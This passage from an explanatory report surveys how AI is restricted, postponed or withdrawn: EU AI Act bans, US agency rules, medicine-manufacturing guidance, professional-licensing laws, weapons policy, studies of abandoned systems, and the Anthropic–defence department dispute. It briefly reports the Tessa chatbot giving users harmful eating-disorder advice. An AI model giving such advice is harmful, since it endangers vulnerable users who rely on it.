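| Not building | The developer, or the client who would pay | New data, money or expertise |
| Postponing | The developer or a regulator | A date, or evidence named in advance |
| Restricting to some cases | The organisation using the AI, or its supplier through the contract | Better results in the excluded cases |
| Withdrawing | The organisation using the AI, its supplier, or a court | A repaired version |
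| Prohibiting | A legislature or regulator | An amendment or exemption |

The minister cannot authorise any driverless cars in Britain until the statement of safety principles takes effect, so their use is postponed. A postponement with no stated end can have the same effect as a ban without anyone having to justify it.

### Restricting AI to some cases

*When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) proposes "algorithmic resignation", in which an organisation deliberately leaves people to decide without an AI's help. A hospital might hide the AI's outputs when the system is uncertain or the case is unlike its training data. It might also give junior doctors more access than senior ones, or make an overconfident expert look at the AI's prediction. A law firm might allow ChatGPT for internal research but not for dealings with clients.

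Like resignation, selective prediction hands doubtful cases to a person, but resignation can also depend on who that person is and what the law requires. The mammography experiments showed that people find wrong advice hard to ignore, so hiding a doubtful output can be better than showing it with a warning.

Suppose a doctor is right in a share *u* of cases unaided, *a* when the AI shows a right output and *b* when it shows a wrong one. If *q* is the chance that the AI is right, showing its output helps only when *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* is greater than *u*, or

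*q* > (*u* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

For a senior doctor with *u* = 85%, *a* = 95% and *b* = 40%, the hospital should show the output only when the AI is more than 82% likely to be right. For a junior doctor with *u* = 70%, *a* = 90% and *b* = 20%, the threshold is 71%. The junior should see the output more often, even though wrong outputs mislead juniors more. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad and needs well-calibrated confidence scores.

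Bhatt and Sargeant want organisations to build such limits into the software, because staff and managers may have their own reasons to use AI too much. They also warn that barring only some staff could amount to unequal treatment, in which case a warning might be better than a block. Their paper proposes resignation but doesn't test whether it reduces errors.

### Purposes that the EU prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain AI practices because of their purpose. The European Commission lists nine, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur says on its *Prohibited practices* page that the article targets practices that inherently violate fundamental rights and EU values, and that each case must be assessed individually.

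The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring doesn't depend on an error rate, so a more accurate score would still be illegal. Article 5, which contains the ban, doesn't exclude AI from any safety-critical role as such. Surgical robots and transport systems must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems instead, and the ban on emotion recognition has an exception for medical and safety reasons.

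Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth applies from December 2026 and covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) counts the ninth as two bans. They don't concern physical accidents, but their combination of an absolute rule and a conditional one could be useful for safety-critical roles.

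According to the European Union's explanation of the amendment, makers may not sell a system intended to produce such material. They may sell a general image generator unless this output is foreseeable and reproducible and they lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it. Effective filters therefore make a general image generator lawful, but not a system intended to produce the material. A similar law on physical safety could ban any weapon built to attack civilians, but ban a driverless car only while its maker lacks adequate protection against a known hazard.

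artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 112* explains that the Commission reviews the list of bans every year. A Portuguese government notice, *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), announced the latest report in June. The digital rights group EDRi objects that the EU rushed the new ban through and bypassed this review. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) also complains that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. The EU's justification was urgency, since these image generators had spread widely after it passed the Act. An annual review may be too slow for such a case, but a hurried ban leaves less time to find gaps such as exports.

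### When US agencies must stop using AI

US federal agencies must stop using a "high-impact" AI system if they haven't managed its risks as the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires. OMB set this rule in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that this includes AI used for medical diagnosis, for safety-critical functions of infrastructure, and for moving vehicles or industrial equipment that could seriously injure people. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees it.

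Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate, and let the public comment. The assessment must consider the effects of not using AI as well as those of using it. OMB doesn't require a person to approve every action, because a safety mechanism may need to act immediately.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must safely discontinue any high-impact use that doesn't comply. The memorandum sets no maximum error rate, so an agency might keep a mediocre gas detector with complete documents but would have to switch off an accurate one that had no impact assessment. OMB also tells agencies to stop using an AI if they can't properly reduce its risks, but each agency judges for itself whether it can.

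The rule also allows three exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, though people should be able to opt out when possible. An agency can also decide in writing that a use is not high-impact, even if the rule presumes it is.

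The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. Some, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some uses or were still finishing the work, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying a use may be correct, since an AI's output can inform a decision without being its main basis. But an agency that wants to keep its AI has a reason to find that the rule doesn't apply. FedScoop reports that agencies vary substantially in which uses they disclose as high-impact.

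OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to list a discontinued system as "retired" in one more annual inventory, after which they may leave it out. Comparing withdrawals over several years would therefore require checking old inventories.

### Generative models in medicine manufacturing

The European Commission's draft Annex 22, released for consultation in July 2025, would add rules on AI to the EU's guidelines for making medicines. It would exclude generative AI, including large language models, from critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would also exclude models that keep learning in use and models that can give different outputs for the same input. A factory could still use a fixed, tested image classifier to look for glass particles in vials. It could also use a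 language model for less critical work if qualified staff took responsibility for the output.

An inspector can easily apply this rule, because a model's type is much easier to establish than its error rate. The rule also responds to a real weakness, since a few of the financial tools Ahuja tested failed only because their answers were inconsistent.

But a consistent system can still be inaccurate. A fixed classifier that misses a certain kind of glass particle will miss it every time. The ban would still exclude a generative model that caught 99.9% of particles. The ban makes sense while makers can't show that generative models are reliable enough. If they could, patients would gain nothing from the ban, and regulators would have to revise the annex before factories could use the better system.

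### Work reserved for people

Some American states reserve certain decisions for licensed professionals. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions and from communicating with clients as a therapist. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work and for drafting treatment plans that they review and approve. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation.

The Illinois law has a safety rationale, because chatbots have given dangerous advice. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, which gave users harmful and triggering advice. But the ban would also apply to a chatbot that had proved as safe as a good therapist, and some people who can't afford a therapist would then get no help. To defend the ban in that case, someone would need one of the arguments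 for having a human decide, such as the value of talking to a person who can understand suffering.

California's narrower rule on health insurance, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI to review treatment requests, but only a licensed professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The law focuses on wrong refusals because they can physically harm patients by leaving them untreated, whereas wrong approvals cost the insurer money.

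A rule that a professional must decide each refusal protects patients only if the professional reviews the case rather than just signing off. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A state could address this by auditing how often reviewers overturn refusals that later prove wrong.

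### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

Neither the EU AI Act nor M-25-21 governs military weapons. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. M-25-21 excludes national security systems and refers agencies to other policies for them, including the defence department's Directive 3000.09.

The 2023 version of that directive allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Exemptions include certain defensive systems that an operator supervises, which fits the earlier example of a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The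 directive calls for realistic testing but sets no maximum rate of wrongful attacks, so approval depends on what the senior officials consider good enough.

American policy on nuclear launch is stricter. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human actions. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

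Congress's wording would still allow a person to approve a launch because an AI had reported an attack. The wording in the 2022 posture review protects better against a false alarm because it also covers the information that reaches the president. However, a later administration can replace a posture review without changing the law.

These rules respond differently to better technology.

| Rule | What keeps the AI out | Would proof of high accuracy lift the restriction? |
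|---|---|---|
| Article 5, social scoring | The purpose | No |
| Article 5, general image generators | A foreseeable harmful output without adequate safeguards | Yes, if it showed that the safeguards work |
| M-25-21 | Missing risk management | Only in part, since agencies must also complete the other practices |
| Draft Annex 22 | A generative model in a critical application | No |
| Illinois and California laws | A task reserved for professionals | No |
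| Directive 3000.09 | Missing approval from senior officials | It could persuade them |
| US nuclear policy | The lack of human action in a launch | No |

If a restriction will stay in place however accurate AI becomes, it needs a justification other than error rates, or the public will eventually lose the benefit of better machines. The restrictions on social scoring and nuclear launch have such a justification. The restriction in Annex 22 rests mainly on the fact that generative models are currently hard to validate, so a fixed review date would be useful.

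### Why organisations drop AI systems

Most decisions not to use AI don't come from a law. To find the reasons, Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 systems that their owners had abandoned. They also surveyed 28 people who commission, build or monitor AI, and these respondents described 12 abandoned systems. A system could be abandoned for several reasons.

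| Reason for abandonment | Database (91 systems) | Survey (12 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest | 48 | 6 |
| Legal concerns | 38 | 1 |
| Technical or data problems | 26 | 11 |
| Lack of money, skills or computing power | 4 | 6 |
| Organisational priorities | 3 | 8 |

Four of the database counts in Chappidi and Singh's summary table differ from those in their text. The largest difference is for organisational priorities, where the table gives 10. The table's survey column also adds five systems that respondents thought their organisations should have dropped but didn't. With those included, technical problems affected 14 of 17 systems and resource problems affected nine.

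The two samples give nearly opposite results because they contain different kinds of failure. The database records harms and controversies that became public, so 85% of its abandoned systems were already in use. Reporters can cover a protest about bias, but they rarely learn what happens in a budget meeting. The survey's respondents see projects fail inside their organisations, and only one of the survey's 12 systems had been deployed.

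Suppose companies abandon 1,000 AI systems, 900 because they don't work or cost too much and 100 because of an ethical scandal. If 1% of the first group and 80% of the second reach a public database, it will contain 9 technical or cost failures and 80 scandals. Ethical concerns would account for about 90% of the cases in the database but only 10% of all abandonments. These numbers are invented, but they show why the 81 out of 91 can't be read as the share of AI projects that fail on ethical grounds.

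The survey covered only 12 systems, too few for reliable percentages. Its respondents volunteered through professional networks, and they may have preferred to report a data problem rather than an ethical one. The reasons stated in the database can also mislead. Critics attacked Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, for producing misinformation, but the university's public statement on its withdrawal mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

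Few of the systems in the survey were safety-critical, so neither sample shows why hospitals or plant operators give up AI. One case does suggest that a technical problem can protect the public by ending a project before it harms anyone. A team trying to identify high-risk labour operations stopped while still defining the task, partly because reliable records of offenders were hard to obtain. The owners of a system to predict criminality abandoned it only after building it, although it also had no valid way to measure what it claimed to predict. Developers can find such problems early by asking at the start how anyone will know whether an output is right.

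Most respondents reported no formal process for deciding whether to build a system. Five systems went ahead despite objections. In one case, a practitioner warned a client that software for extracting lease details might make up details, but the client wanted AI anyway.

Johnson and colleagues studied campaigns against harmful algorithms instead of internal decisions. They chose 40 well-documented cases, of which 24 ended in abandonment. The events in these campaigns fell into six phases, which could repeat or overlap:

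1. Discovery: people learn that the system exists or does harm.
2. Diagnosis: critics test it or investigate how its owner designed it.
3. Dissemination: they publicise what they found.
4. Dialogue: the owner answers, or refuses to.
5. Decision: the owner or an authority keeps, repairs or abandons the system.
6. Death: the owner stops using the system and deals, or fails to deal, with past harm.

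A user of the Tessa chatbot posted an infographic on Instagram about its advice. An executive of the association behind the chatbot accused her of lying, then retracted the accusation after an outcry, and the association later abandoned the chatbot. Consumer products like Tessa were withdrawn faster than systems that officials used on people who didn't know about them. Oregon's human services department had for four years piloted a tool for predicting child maltreatment, and decided to drop it two weeks after an Associated Press story.

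Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice. Court cases took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts before winning a settlement. Public pressure is a poor safeguard for a hospital alert or an industrial controller because the people at risk may never learn that an AI was involved.

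The researchers picked cases with enough public documents and a range of subjects, so the 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate for campaigns. They also counted a product as abandoned if one customer dropped it. Several cities dropped PredPol, which forecasts where crimes will happen, but its maker went on selling it elsewhere under a new company name. Chappidi and Singh were stricter and left out systems that came back, such as Uber's driverless car. Uber suspended testing after the fatal crash in Tempe but later resumed it in Pittsburgh.

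Owners also found a system harder to abandon when other work depended on it. After a court ruled against the algorithm that Arkansas used to allocate home care, officials had to quickly find another way to assess patients. Johnson and colleagues recommend that owners prepare and budget for a fallback. In a safety-critical role, owners have to do this before deployment, because a plant can't run without leak detection while its staff relearn how to do it themselves.

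### Anthropic and the US defence department

A supplier can also restrict its product against a customer's wishes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a contract with the US defence department worth up to $200 million. The company refused to allow the models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree.

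Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement the day before. His main objection on weapons was that today's leading models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He also argued that such weapons need oversight that doesn't yet exist. He accepted that they might one day be essential for defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable.

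He objected to surveillance for a different reason, arguing that AI could assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a full picture of anyone's life and so threaten basic liberties. A more accurate model would increase that threat. Anthropic's refusal on surveillance is therefore closer to a prohibition than its refusal on weapons, which is a postponement. The company did not argue that machines should never decide to kill.

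The department said it had no plans to use AI for either purpose. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful military operations its product could support. Unlike companies, officials answer to elected leaders, and commanders need to know that a tool won't become unavailable during an operation because its supplier disapproves.

This is a good argument about who should set military policy, but it doesn't answer the point about reliability. A use can be lawful and still unsafe, particularly since Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum error rate. A model's maker is also well placed to know its weaknesses, just as the maker of a medical scanner is expected to state what the scanner can't detect. Amodei's case would be stronger if he had named the test results that would change his mind. Without those results, the department can't tell when a refusal based on reliability would end.

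Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither court decided whether the models were reliable enough for weapons.

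OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. It said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If a customer can switch suppliers, one company's refusal keeps AI out of a role only when its competitors hold to the same limit or the law imposes it on everyone.
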